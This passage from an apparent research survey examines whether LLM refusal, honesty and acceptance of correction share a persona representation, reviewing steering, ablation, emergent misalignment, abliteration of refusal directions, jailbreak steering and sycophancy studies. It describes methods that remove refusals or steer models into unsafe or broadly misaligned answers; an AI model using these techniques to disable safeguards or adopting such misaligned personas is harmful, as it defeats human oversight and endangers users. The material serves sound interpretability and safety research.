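Even a direction that steers exactly one behavior need not be the direction that the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from a linear approximation. A model turns its final activations into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. For a small push $\alpha v$ at one layer, the change in the logits is roughly $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities of the logits to the activations. If some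 vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever $J$ ignores at least one dimension of the activations.

The two vectors can point in very different directions. Suppose the toy model has a fourth coordinate $u$ that affects no behavior. In the shared design, steering along $p + u$ and along $p - u$ raises every score by the same amount, although these vectors are at right angles.

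Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They compared steering with a vector alone to steering with the same vector plus a random perpendicular one, and used classifiers to score the resulting texts. The average effect size (the difference between the two mean scores divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Values below 0.2 are negligible by convention. They also extracted each vector by both difference of means and principal component analysis. The two versions had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, but their effects on the trait scores were similar.

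The experimental evidence is weaker than the algebraic argument. In one test, on prompts like those used for the extraction, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. The logits also moved more than the argument predicts. In Qwen, the formality vector shifted the next-token logits by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector to it shifted them by a further 40.9 units. The outputs therefore differed, even if the classifiers could not tell them apart.

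To test whether two behaviors depend on the same representation, an experimenter has to steer one and measure the change in the other, because comparing their vectors can mislead. A researcher might extract one direction for honesty and another for refusal and find a cosine similarity near zero, but the two directions could share every component that affects the model's output and differ only in components that don't. A high similarity could come from a shared feature, such as a formal tone, that has nothing to do with either behavior.

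### Directions the model does not normally use

Steering can also produce a behavior through a route that the model never uses in normal operation. The previous section gave the algebra of this dormant-pathway illusion for patching, where an experimenter copies a direction's value from one run into another. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

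$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The input affects the output only through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ changes with the input but does not affect the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we now copy along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not include $h_3$. The input is 3, with hidden values $(3, 0, 3)$, and we copy from a run on 5, with hidden values $(5, 0, 5)$. The projections on $v$ are $3/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$. The hidden values become $(4, 1, 3)$ and the output is $2 + 3 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. An experimenter who tested only this direction would conclude that it carries the input. Makelov and colleagues point out that the division into used and unused directions is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the coordinates would give $v$ the role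 of $h_3$.

In a real network the division is less arbitrary. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which one person hands something to another, and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct recipient. A single direction inside one MLP layer reduced it by 46.7%, although copying the whole layer's activations did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model cannot read, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream that really does carry the information kept almost all of its effect under the same treatment, with 127.5% left of 140.7%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong person.)

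Tanyel and Ayvaz treat this illusion as one case of a more general pattern. Let $\Delta$ be the change in a model's state between two inputs, and $w$ the sensitivity of the output to that state. To a first approximation, copying the whole state changes the output by $w^\top \Delta$, while copying only the part along a unit vector $d$ changes it by $(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$. If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, because the output does not depend on the component that changed. But copying along the direction halfway between them, $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

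They trained directions at 18,221 locations in six small models. At 16,489 of these (about 90%), the trained direction moved the output significantly further than copying the whole state did. At 4,300 locations, the direction had an effect even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect.

Most persona directions are less exposed to this problem because they are differences of means between two sets of responses, which cannot contain a component that never varies. The latents in GPT-4o are an intermediate case. Wang and colleagues chose the final ten for their effect on misalignment, but only from latents whose activity had risen after the fine-tuning, which excludes directions that were inactive both before and after.

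Steering with a large multiple of the difference of means brings back some of the risk. Adding the difference once shifts the activations by the average gap between the two sets of responses, so experimenters can judge larger multiples against that shift.

### Strong steering and impressionable judges

Strong steering damages the model as well as changing its character, and the damage can look like a change in safety. A model that writes nonsense gives fewer harmful responses, but it also gives fewer clear refusals. The same broken model would look safer if an experimenter reported only the harmful response rate, and more dangerous if they reported only the refusal rate. This is why Wang and colleagues limited incoherence and Lu and colleagues ran capability benchmarks alongside their harm tests.

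Unrelated behaviors can also appear linked because of how they are measured. Most of these experiments use a second language model to judge the answers, and that judge could show a halo effect, the tendency of human raters who form a good impression of a person on one quality to rate that person higher on others. If steering only made answers sound warmer and more careful, such a judge might raise its scores for honesty, harmlessness and openness to correction together. The direction would then appear to improve three behaviors when it had changed only the tone.

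Checking a judge against human readings shows whether it rates one quality accurately, but not whether its ratings of different qualities are independent. Lu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 responses, and Wang and colleagues read samples of high-scoring answers by hand. Venkatesh and Kurapath used a single general-purpose classifier to score politeness, truthfulness and agreeableness. Such a classifier probably responds more to whether a text sounds truthful than to whether it is true.

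Researchers can reduce the influence of a judge's impressions by measuring each behavior with a concrete test. They can measure honesty with questions that have known answers, refusal by checking whether the response contains the requested help, and acceptance of correction by checking whether the model changes course after its developers object. They can also score each behavior with a different judge, or without one.

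### A conscientious persona that made a model less safe

Unrelated behaviors might rise together, but in one experiment a safe-sounding trait and safe behavior moved in opposite directions. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 25 personas from psychology's five standard personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They gave models these personas by describing them in the instructions, by adding example dialogues to the description, or by steering. They asked the models roughly 380 harmful questions in eight areas, such as medicine and cybersecurity, and used a safety classifier to count unsafe answers.

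When given a description of a highly conscientious and highly agreeable persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of the questions. When the researchers steered the model towards that persona, the rate was 81.8%, higher than for any other persona, including one that combined manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. The unsafe answers were coherent and on topic, so general damage to the model does not explain them.

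Li and colleagues tested whether the contrast arose because steering imposes the persona more strongly than a description does. They matched the two methods on how strongly the persona showed in answers to harmless questions, and the contrast remained. They also weakened the steering until its overall rate of unsafe answers was below that of the descriptions. The ranking of personas by danger under steering was still nearly the reverse of the ranking under descriptions, with a correlation of −0.90. The reported p-value of 0.037 is consistent with a comparison of only five personas.

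They offer a geometric explanation, which they describe as partial and limited to one model. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from the direction that controls refusal, so steering towards conscientiousness also steers away from refusal. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits that points towards refusal. The geometry may reflect a simpler cause. A conscientious, agreeable worker does what people ask and does it thoroughly, so the steering may have strengthened diligence in carrying out requests more than moral scruples.

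The steered persona is a composite direction by construction, since Li and colleagues added the vectors for its separate traits:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \sum_t d_t\, \hat v_t, \qquad d_t \in \{+1, -1\}.$$

The trait vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.09, so their sum does not represent a single character that the model already had. Steering towards "conscientious" also evidently did not put Llama in the state it enters when prompted to play a conscientious person. At the layers most relevant to safety, activations from the two kinds of prompting had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other, while steered activations had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20 with the prompted ones.

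Steering itself caused much of the danger. Averaged over all the personas, Llama gave unsafe answers 61.8% of the time when steered, compared with 17.3% when given a description of the persona instead. The reversal does not hold in every model. Across personas, steered Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers 9.5% to 11.7% of the time, and steered Qwen3.5-27B did so 1.5% to 5.2% of the time. The reversal did appear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, where steering toward the conscientious and agreeable persona produced unsafe answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the neutral one. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, showed no clear pattern.

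This is evidence against inferring a direction's effect on safety from its name. It is weaker evidence against the shared-persona structure, because Llama's ordinary refusals might depend on a persona representation that the summed trait vectors missed.

### Controls that help

If a matched random direction also changes all the behaviors, the effect comes from disturbing the model, not from the chosen direction in particular. But a random direction is a weak control. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that Llama's activations at the middle layer vary appreciably in only 59 of their 4,096 dimensions. On average, a random vector has only about 1.4% of its squared length in those dimensions, so adding it may have little effect on the rest of the model. A stronger control is a difference vector unrelated to safety, such as the vector between two harmless roles or two topics. This vector changes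 the activations in ways that affect the model's later computation, and a persona direction should have a much larger effect on safe behavior than this vector does.

Dose-response curves show how each behavior changes as steering gets stronger, both towards the persona and away from it. The curves matter most over the range of values that the model produces without steering. They need not be straight. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, latent 10 became more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

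Plotting one behavior against another gives a sharper comparison from the same data. In the shared design, refusal and honesty both depend on a single number, so every intervention that raises refusal by a given amount raises honesty by the same amount, and all the points lie on one line. In the separate design, steering along the composite $c$ also produces that line, but steering along $e_1$ moves the points off it, because refusal rises while honesty stays the same. The experimenter can therefore distinguish the designs by steering along several directions, but not by steering along one direction at many strengths.

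Every point on the curves should have a coherence score. Incoherent answers should be counted separately, as neither safe nor unsafe. A capability benchmark can catch damage that leaves the text fluent. Lu and colleagues included a test of emotional intelligence because they suspected their intervention might harm it.

The most informative control is to extract a direction from one behavior and test it on the others. In the toy model, let each row stand for a direction extracted from one behavior, and each column for the effect of a unit of steering on refusal, honesty and the acceptance of correction:

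$$M_{\text{shared}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A direction extracted from refusals raises all three scores in the shared design and only refusal in the separate one. The test that a composite direction passes doesn't produce these matrices of each direction's effect on each behavior, because it starts from examples in which all the behaviors differ at once. Even a full matrix would not show whether the common cause is a persona or a harm signal. Outside the toy model, the Llama finding provides one entry, the negative effect of a conscientiousness direction on refusal.

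The method depends on examples that differ only in refusal. Suppose the refusals used for extraction are also slightly more honest than the compliant answers, so that the difference of means is $e_1 + 0.3\,e_2$. Steering by one unit along the normalized direction then raises refusal by 0.96 and honesty by 0.29, even though the two mechanisms are separate. To guard against this, an experimenter can compare refusals and compliant answers to the same request, and check that the two sets score equally on honesty before extracting the direction.

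## Removing a direction and watching other behaviors

Ablation tests how a model behaves without a direction, whereas steering adds more of it. If refusal, honesty and acceptance of correction all depend on one persona representation, removing that representation should weaken all three. This result supports a shared representation only if the model's unrelated abilities survive the removal and removing a matched control direction doesn't change the three behaviors.

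Ablation avoids one weakness of steering. Adding a direction can change a model's behavior even if the model's activation along it always stays near zero, but removing that direction has almost no effect. The ablation test can still give the wrong result, since a model with separate mechanisms can pass it and a model with a shared persona can fail it.

### Ablation in the toy model

In the toy model, a comparison of safe and reckless behavior yields the direction $p$ in the shared design, where the state is $p$ itself. In the separate design, where each behavior reads its own coordinate, it yields the composite direction $c = (e_1 + e_2 + e_3)/\sqrt{3}$, and the state is $\sqrt{3}\,c$. Removing the extracted direction gives

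$$\text{shared: } x' = p - p\,(p^\top p) = 0, \qquad \text{separate: } x' = \sqrt{3}\,c - c\,(c^\top \sqrt{3}\,c) = 0.$$

The scores for refusal, honesty and accepting correction all fall from 1 to 0 in both designs. The test is therefore misleading, because the three behaviors disappear together even in a model where they are unrelated.

The trouble is that all three mechanisms were active in the state used for the test. Suppose instead that the user asks for help with a burglary, and the conversation contains no factual question and no correction. In the separate design the state is now $e_1$, and removing the composite direction gives

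$$x' = e_1 - c\,(c^\top e_1) = e_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3},\, -\tfrac{1}{3},\, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

The refusal score is still 0.67. In the shared design, any state with a refusal score of 1 has a component of 1 along $p$, so removing $p$ lowers the score to 0.

Testing refusal alone isn't enough, because a composite direction might consist mostly of refusal. If $c = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + w_3 e_3$, with squared weights that add up to 1, then behavior $i$ loses a fraction $w_i^2$ of its score in a context that calls only for that behavior, and the three losses add up to 1. In the shared design each behavior loses its whole score, so the losses add up to 3. Real networks are not linear, so these totals are only a rough guide, but they show why each behavior needs its own test context.

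An experimenter can also remove a direction that belongs to one behavior and measure another. Let $r_1$ be the readout for refusal and $r_2$ the readout for honesty, with an angle $\theta$ between them, and let both scores start at 1. After the removal of $r_1$, honesty is

$$s_2' = r_2^\top\big(x - r_1 r_1^\top x\big) = s_2 - (r_2^\top r_1)\,s_1 = 1 - \cos\theta.$$

Honesty stays at 1 with a cosine of 0, falls to 0.7 with a cosine of 0.3, and falls to 0 with a cosine of 1. The middle case is hard to interpret because the overlap could be a small persona component in both readouts or something irrelevant, such as a formal tone. In the formula, the loss is also proportional to $s_1$, the refusal score in the current context. If nothing in the conversation calls for refusal, removing the refusal direction may leave honesty intact even when the readouts overlap.

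Refusal looks like one of these middle cases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 groups of prompts. Some groups contained harmful requests, and others had requests that were too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

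Removing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, but refusals for other reasons, such as missing information, continued at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 groups suppressed refusals of every kind, as expected if it combined separate directions. It may not be purely a combination, though, because when Joad and colleagues decomposed the refusal directions with a sparse autoencoder, they found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, along with more specialized ones.

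### Holding a persona subspace out of training

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow topic can make it misbehave broadly, so broad misbehavior is a good place to look for a single cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for that cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

The extraction method controls for content better than an ordinary difference of means. The model generated one response to each question under neutral instructions, then processed that response twice, once with the writer described as giving reckless and harmful guidance and once with the writer described as careful. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in the activations came from the descriptions, though these also differed in wording.

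Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields: medicine, finance, sports and code. In each field, the four leading directions of the differences formed a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The subspaces from different fields had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. They also overlapped somewhat with writing style and the default Assistant direction.

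To remove a subspace, an experimenter subtracts the projection onto all of its directions at once:

$$h' = h - Q Q^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Nadaf applied this at three middle layers throughout a fine-tuning run on risky financial advice, then switched it off before testing. The results therefore show what the model had learned without access to the subspace.

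After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. With the subspace held out, the rate was 0.0% over 2,100 answers. With a random subspace of the same rank held out, it was 27.5%. After a second pass over the training data, the rate was 0.024% with the subspace held out and 25.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The misaligned answers had appeared in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and holding out the subspace removed them from all 58.

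Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned had a much smaller effect. The misalignment rate fell about 36%, from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace left it at 28.2%. The subspace was necessary for the misalignment to form but accounted for only about a third of it afterward. The rest may have depended on other mechanisms, or removing the subspace during use may have been a weaker intervention. The 36% reduction matters more for a claim about mediation because it measures how much of the model's current behavior depends on the subspace.

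Removing the direction completely prevented the broad misbehavior, but it also eliminated the narrow behavior, reckless financial advice, which fell from 90.2% to 0.0%. Before training, Nadaf had set a target that the narrow behavior should fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The judge scored both behaviors on the same alignment scale, so anything that improved the model's answers overall would have lowered both. But the removal might also have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

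Adding the subspace's main direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, had the opposite effect. The share of misaligned answers rose with the size of the addition, up to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers over that range.

Edits to the weights, the learned numbers each layer uses to compute its output, were much less effective. When Nadaf stopped training updates from changing the weights along the subspace, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Three edits made after training also failed to remove the misalignment. In one, about 97% of the removed representation formed again inside the subspace it was meant to clear. All three edits used the same method to translate the subspace into weights, so a different edit might work. An experimenter who had tried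 only weight edits would have concluded that the subspace hardly mattered.

The random control also has a weakness. A random subspace with 4 of 5,120 dimensions contains on average about 0.08% of a vector's squared length, while the persona subspace contains a much larger share of the squared length of the model's activations. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing any four directions that the model uses heavily. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation and that all the results come from one model.

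None of the listed experiments removed the subspace from the original, well-behaved model and then measured refusal, honesty and acceptance of correction. This is the larger gap in the evidence for a shared persona structure. The results are strong evidence that many kinds of misbehavior can have a common origin, but they don't show whether ordinary safe behavior has one.

### A compliant persona and ordinary refusal

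Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, directly tested ordinary refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 313 harmful requests. Their persona direction, for a trait they called "compliant", was the difference between each model's activations under instructions to share information fully and under instructions to withhold it.

Llama normally refused 97.4% of the requests. Steering it towards the compliant persona at layer 20 cut this to 1.6%. When the researchers also removed the persona direction at that layer after steering, refusals returned to 96.8%. Removing a random direction at layer 22 instead left refusals at 1.6%. The researchers concluded that the persona controls whether the model expresses refusal, and that refusal therefore depends on the persona.

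The return to 96.8% follows from algebra. Let $h$ be the unsteered state at layer 20, $\hat v$ the unit vector along the persona direction, and $\beta$ the size of the addition. The researchers' code adds the vector first and then removes the component along $\hat v$:

$$h' = (h + \beta \hat v) - \hat v \hat v^\top (h + \beta \hat v) = h + \beta \hat v - \hat v \hat v^\top h - \beta \hat v = h - \hat v \hat v^\top h.$$

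The ablation cancels the addition completely, whatever its size, and leaves the model in the same state as if the experimenters had only removed the persona component from its normal activations. Zhong and Li list no condition with ablation alone, but this condition is equivalent to one.

Removing the component from the unsteered model lowered the refusal rate from 97.4% to 96.8%, a net difference of two requests out of 313. In Qwen, the rate fell from 69.0% to 67.1%. Adding a large amount of the component broke refusal, but ordinary refusal did not need it at this layer.

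The results at other layers fit this reading too. Removing the direction at layer 18 left Llama's refusal rate at 1.9%. It could not have restored refusal, because the researchers added the vector at layer 20. Removing the direction at layer 22 brought refusal back to 85.9%, but removing it at layer 24 brought it back only to 49.8%, because the intervening layers had already processed the added vector and passed on its effects in other directions. Zhong and Li take the pattern as evidence that the persona acts in a particular band of late layers, but it would also appear if the band began wherever the researchers steered.

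Refusal could still depend on the model's character despite a limited null result like this, because the removal happened at only one layer. Earlier layers may already have used the component, and later layers may have written it back. Jalal-Kamali removed a direction at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B for this reason. Even then, the model asked for clarification instead of answering in 9 of 50 cases in one half of the data, down from 21, and in 5 in the other half, down from 23.

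The experiment also covers only one direction, derived from a contrast between sharing and withholding information. That contrast is narrower than a character, and the direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the researchers' version of the Assistant Axis. If the model's activations normally have almost no component along it when a user makes a harmful request, removing that component would change little and so reveal little. A broader persona representation could still support refusal in both models.

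### Self-repair and redundancy

Removing a representation that a model uses can have little visible effect, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled in language models recalling facts, another layer had a larger effect than before and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads across a wide range of ordinary text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

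Networks can compensate for the removal of a component even though they never encounter such damage during training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that some of the compensating parts already counteract the component in the intact model and stop doing so when it is removed.

They tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

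$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core neurons. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component counteracts them. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. A component that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then risen.

Suppose a persona direction adds 3 units to a model's tendency to refuse, while a later component that responds to the direction subtracts 2. Removing the direction removes both contributions, so the tendency to refuse falls by only 1. That is the correct total effect, but it understates how strongly the direction directly pushes towards refusal. If the opposing component affects refusal but not honesty, the two behaviors will fall by different amounts even though they share a cause.

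The scale also shows how misleading it can be to set a projection to zero. Say a persona direction has a projection of 10 when the model plays its default character and 6 when it plays a con man. The midpoint is $m = 8$. For a context with a normal value $a$, setting the projection to $v$ corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}.$$

With $v = 0$, this is −4 for the default character and +4 for the con man. Zero lies far beyond the con man's value, so the "removal" pushes the model strongly in his direction, much as steering would. Setting the projection to 8 in both contexts would remove only the difference between the characters. Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight-line rule stopped holding beyond $\lambda = -1$, so the effects of such large shifts are harder to predict.

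Redundancy can hide a shared cause even if nothing pushes against it. Suppose a model stores its character twice, along perpendicular directions $p$ and $b$, and each behavior follows whichever copy is stronger:

$$s_i = \max(p^\top x,\; b^\top x), \qquad x = p + b.$$

Removing $p$ or $b$ alone leaves every score at 1, but removing both takes every score to 0. An experimenter who tested the directions one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing a whole subspace, as Nadaf did, makes this mistake less likely but also removes more unrelated information.

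### General damage

Removing a direction can also weaken several behaviors that have no common cause, because the model works less well. Every direction in a residual stream probably carries a mixture of features, since a network has many more features to represent than it has dimensions.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) gives a particularly clean example using "abliteration", the practice of permanently removing a refusal direction from a model's weights. The study compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with versions that a third party had abliterated. Each week, every model predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall, based on the same written briefings. The four models made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task, so there were no refusals to remove.

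The modified models still behaved differently, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma family and 7.4 points in the Qwen family. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both modified models still followed the required answer format, so simple loss of ability does not explain the shift.

Nobody would infer from this that a single persona controls both refusal and stock-market optimism, but a 12-point shift in honesty might well have looked like evidence for a shared mechanism. Before interpreting such a shift, an experimenter needs to know how far removing other heavily used directions would move the same behavior. Fafuła did not test a model with an unrelated direction removed, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect is specific to refusal.

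When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction, 42 of 50 responses changed in wording, but the rate of the target behavior hardly moved. This shows that the intervention affected the output and that rewording alone didn't change the score. Still, a random direction is a weak control for ablation, as it is for steering. A fairer control has the same rank as the ablation being tested and removes a similar share of the activations.

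The scoring method can make damage look greater or smaller than it is. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that disabling 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed how it responded to 520 harmful requests. The model often stated that the act was illegal and unethical instead of saying that it was unable to help. It still refused, but a program that looked for the usual phrases would have counted these responses as failures to refuse.

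Zhong and Li counted refusals with such a program and also used other classifiers. In Llama, 56.2% of responses under compliant steering contained neither a recognized refusal nor harmful content. They describe these responses as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the same steered model coherently answered all 50 harmless test questions. Some of the 56.2% may have been harmless redirections, or refusals worded in ways the program didn't recognize.

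When they combined the steering with an early addition of the refusal direction, their classifiers labeled 95.8% of Llama's responses as successful attacks. A separate judge scoring usable harmful information gave those responses an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The attack labels evidently reflected something other than useful help. Reports of a large change in refusal rate should therefore include a sample of the responses.

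### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem in learning how the mind is organized from patients with brain damage. A patient who can no longer recognize faces but still recognizes objects shows a single dissociation. This suggests separate mechanisms, but perhaps faces are just harder to recognize, and mild damage to one shared mechanism affects the harder task first. If another patient can recognize faces but not objects, the two patients together show a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain.

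The method carries over to ablation. Let $D_{ij}$ be the drop in behavior $j$ after an experimenter removes the direction for behavior $i$:

$$D_{ij} = s_j(\text{intact}) - s_j(\text{direction } i \text{ removed}).$$

Refusal and honesty doubly dissociate if removing the refusal direction mainly harms refusal and removing the honesty direction mainly harms honesty. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applies a similar rule to language processing. The matching function must drop more than the others, so a general decline does not count as a dissociation. Only one of the study's 300 pairwise comparisons passed its test for double dissociation.

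In the toy model, perfectly shared readouts give equal drops everywhere, while perpendicular readouts give drops only on the diagonal, where $i = j$. Real scores need a common scale before they can be compared. A refusal rate of 97% may barely change when the underlying tendency weakens a lot, because the model was far from complying to begin with, while an honesty score of 60% may change after a small loss. Measuring how much more probable a refusal is than a compliant answer, and doing the equivalent for honesty, avoids some of this distortion.

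Evidence from sycophancy suggests that it is partly separate from refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell in three Qwen3.5 models when a sycophancy-related activation was supplied from outside during training, so that the weights would learn less of it. The models' refusal of direct harmful requests did not consistently improve, and training with random directions sometimes produced equal or larger gains in refusal.

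This is a single dissociation, since sycophancy changed and refusal did not reliably follow. There was also some sign that the two are connected. Ordinary training on sycophantic examples weakened the models' refusals when users applied pressure, and some models trained with the new method partly recovered them. Giving in to a persistent user may involve a tendency that a plain harmful request doesn't trigger.

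Even a double dissociation does not prove separate mechanisms. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), a study of language problems in deliberately damaged models, cites a 1993 finding by Plaut and Shallice that graded damage to a neural network could produce opposite patterns of loss without separate modules. The study therefore treats damage as a stress test of the model, which may not reveal what each part normally does.

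Two behaviors can also dissociate because they separate after a shared starting point. Suppose a persona direction $p$ at an early layer sets the strength of two later directions, $q_1$ for refusal and $q_2$ for honesty:

$$q_1 = p^\top x, \qquad q_2 = p^\top x, \qquad s_1 = q_1, \qquad s_2 = q_2.$$

Removing $q_1$ eliminates refusal and leaves honesty intact, and removing $q_2$ does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet both behaviors depend entirely on the persona. Only removing $p$ at the early layer would reveal this dependence, because both scores would then fall to 0.

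A common gate has the opposite arrangement, in which separate early detectors for danger and for false claims feed into one later direction that holds back the reply. Removing the gate then affects both behaviors, while removing one detector affects only one. Repeating the ablations at several depths can therefore reveal more than any single removal, although a persona that acts at many layers could produce either pattern.

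## Transfer across languages

Researchers run most steering and ablation experiments in English, but people talk to chat models in many languages. A conscientious person who speaks Spanish and Swahili is conscientious in both. If one persona representation carries a model's safe behavior, a direction found in one language should be present in the others, and steering or ablating it there should change the same behaviors. Mechanisms tied to particular wordings should transfer less well, because there is no obvious reason for a filter that learned to react to dangerous English phrases to react to their Swahili equivalents.

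Researchers check that a direction is present by extracting it separately in each language and computing the cosine similarities. They check that it is effective by taking the direction from one language and intervening with it while the model answers in another. The two measurements often give conflicting results.

### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the Assistant Axis (the model's default state minus the average of its other roles) in English and 30 other languages. They used Qwen3-32B, which supports more than 100 languages, and followed Lu and colleagues' procedure with 30 roles and 50 questions. Another model translated all the prompts.

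The smaller sample reduced accuracy only slightly, since the new English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. The other languages' axes had similarities with the English axis ranging from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish), with a mean of 0.743.

Some of that gap could be noise. Suppose each run finds the true unit direction plus a random error of length $\sigma$ at right angles to it. Two runs in the same language then have a cosine similarity of $r = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$, and runs in languages A and B have

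$$\cos_{\text{measured}} = \cos_{\text{true}} \cdot \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

Yoo and colleagues repeated the Swahili extraction, and the two Swahili axes agreed at 0.886. If the Swahili and English axes were identical, their measured similarity would be about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} = 0.93$. Correcting for noise raises the measured similarity only from 0.378 to about 0.41, so noise explains very little of the difference. The correction can't remove errors that both runs share, such as bad translations, and no native speakers checked the translations.

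The axes still seem to have related content. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each language's axis inclines the model to say. In 30 of the 31 languages, the best match was a noun for something offered or prescribed, most often "recommendations" or "policies".

Similarity to English rose with a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive (correlation 0.774). It averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages and 0.577 for those with less than 0.1%. The axis was also longer in languages with more web text, so the default Assistant was further from the other roles.

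Yoo and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations for this trend. The model fully played its role in 82% of responses in the best-resourced languages but only 38% in the least-resourced ones, so the axes for the latter rest on fewer examples. The correlation remained at 0.774 when they used every response, whether or not the model fully played its role. Qwen also splits rare languages into more tokens, which accounted for part of the differences in similarity, but the share of web text still mattered after they controlled for tokenization.

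Chinese does not fit the trend. It has plenty of web text, yet its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 with the English one and averaged 0.509 with the other 29. Those 29 averaged 0.785 among themselves. The Chinese axis was also the longest. Qwen comes from a Chinese developer, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that its Chinese Assistant may be defined partly by following rules, for example on politically sensitive topics. That would make it a somewhat different character from the Assistant in other languages, but they did not test this.

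They then steered the model in nine languages while a jailbreak told it to play an amoral character. Without steering, it gave clear harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Steering towards the Assistant cut this to as little as 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along a language's own axis produced on average 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis. This difference is small, but noticeable relative to the effect of steering away, which was never large. When steering towards the Assistant, the own-language axis reduced harmful help slightly more at every strength, but the difference was significant at only one. Strong steering towards the Assistant worked about equally well along either axis.

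An English direction that only partly matches another language's own direction can still produce most of that direction's effect, but a threshold calibrated on English transfers less well. Lu and colleagues set the threshold for activation capping from English conversations. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state was already below that threshold, so the cap would alter normal answers.

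### Refusal directions

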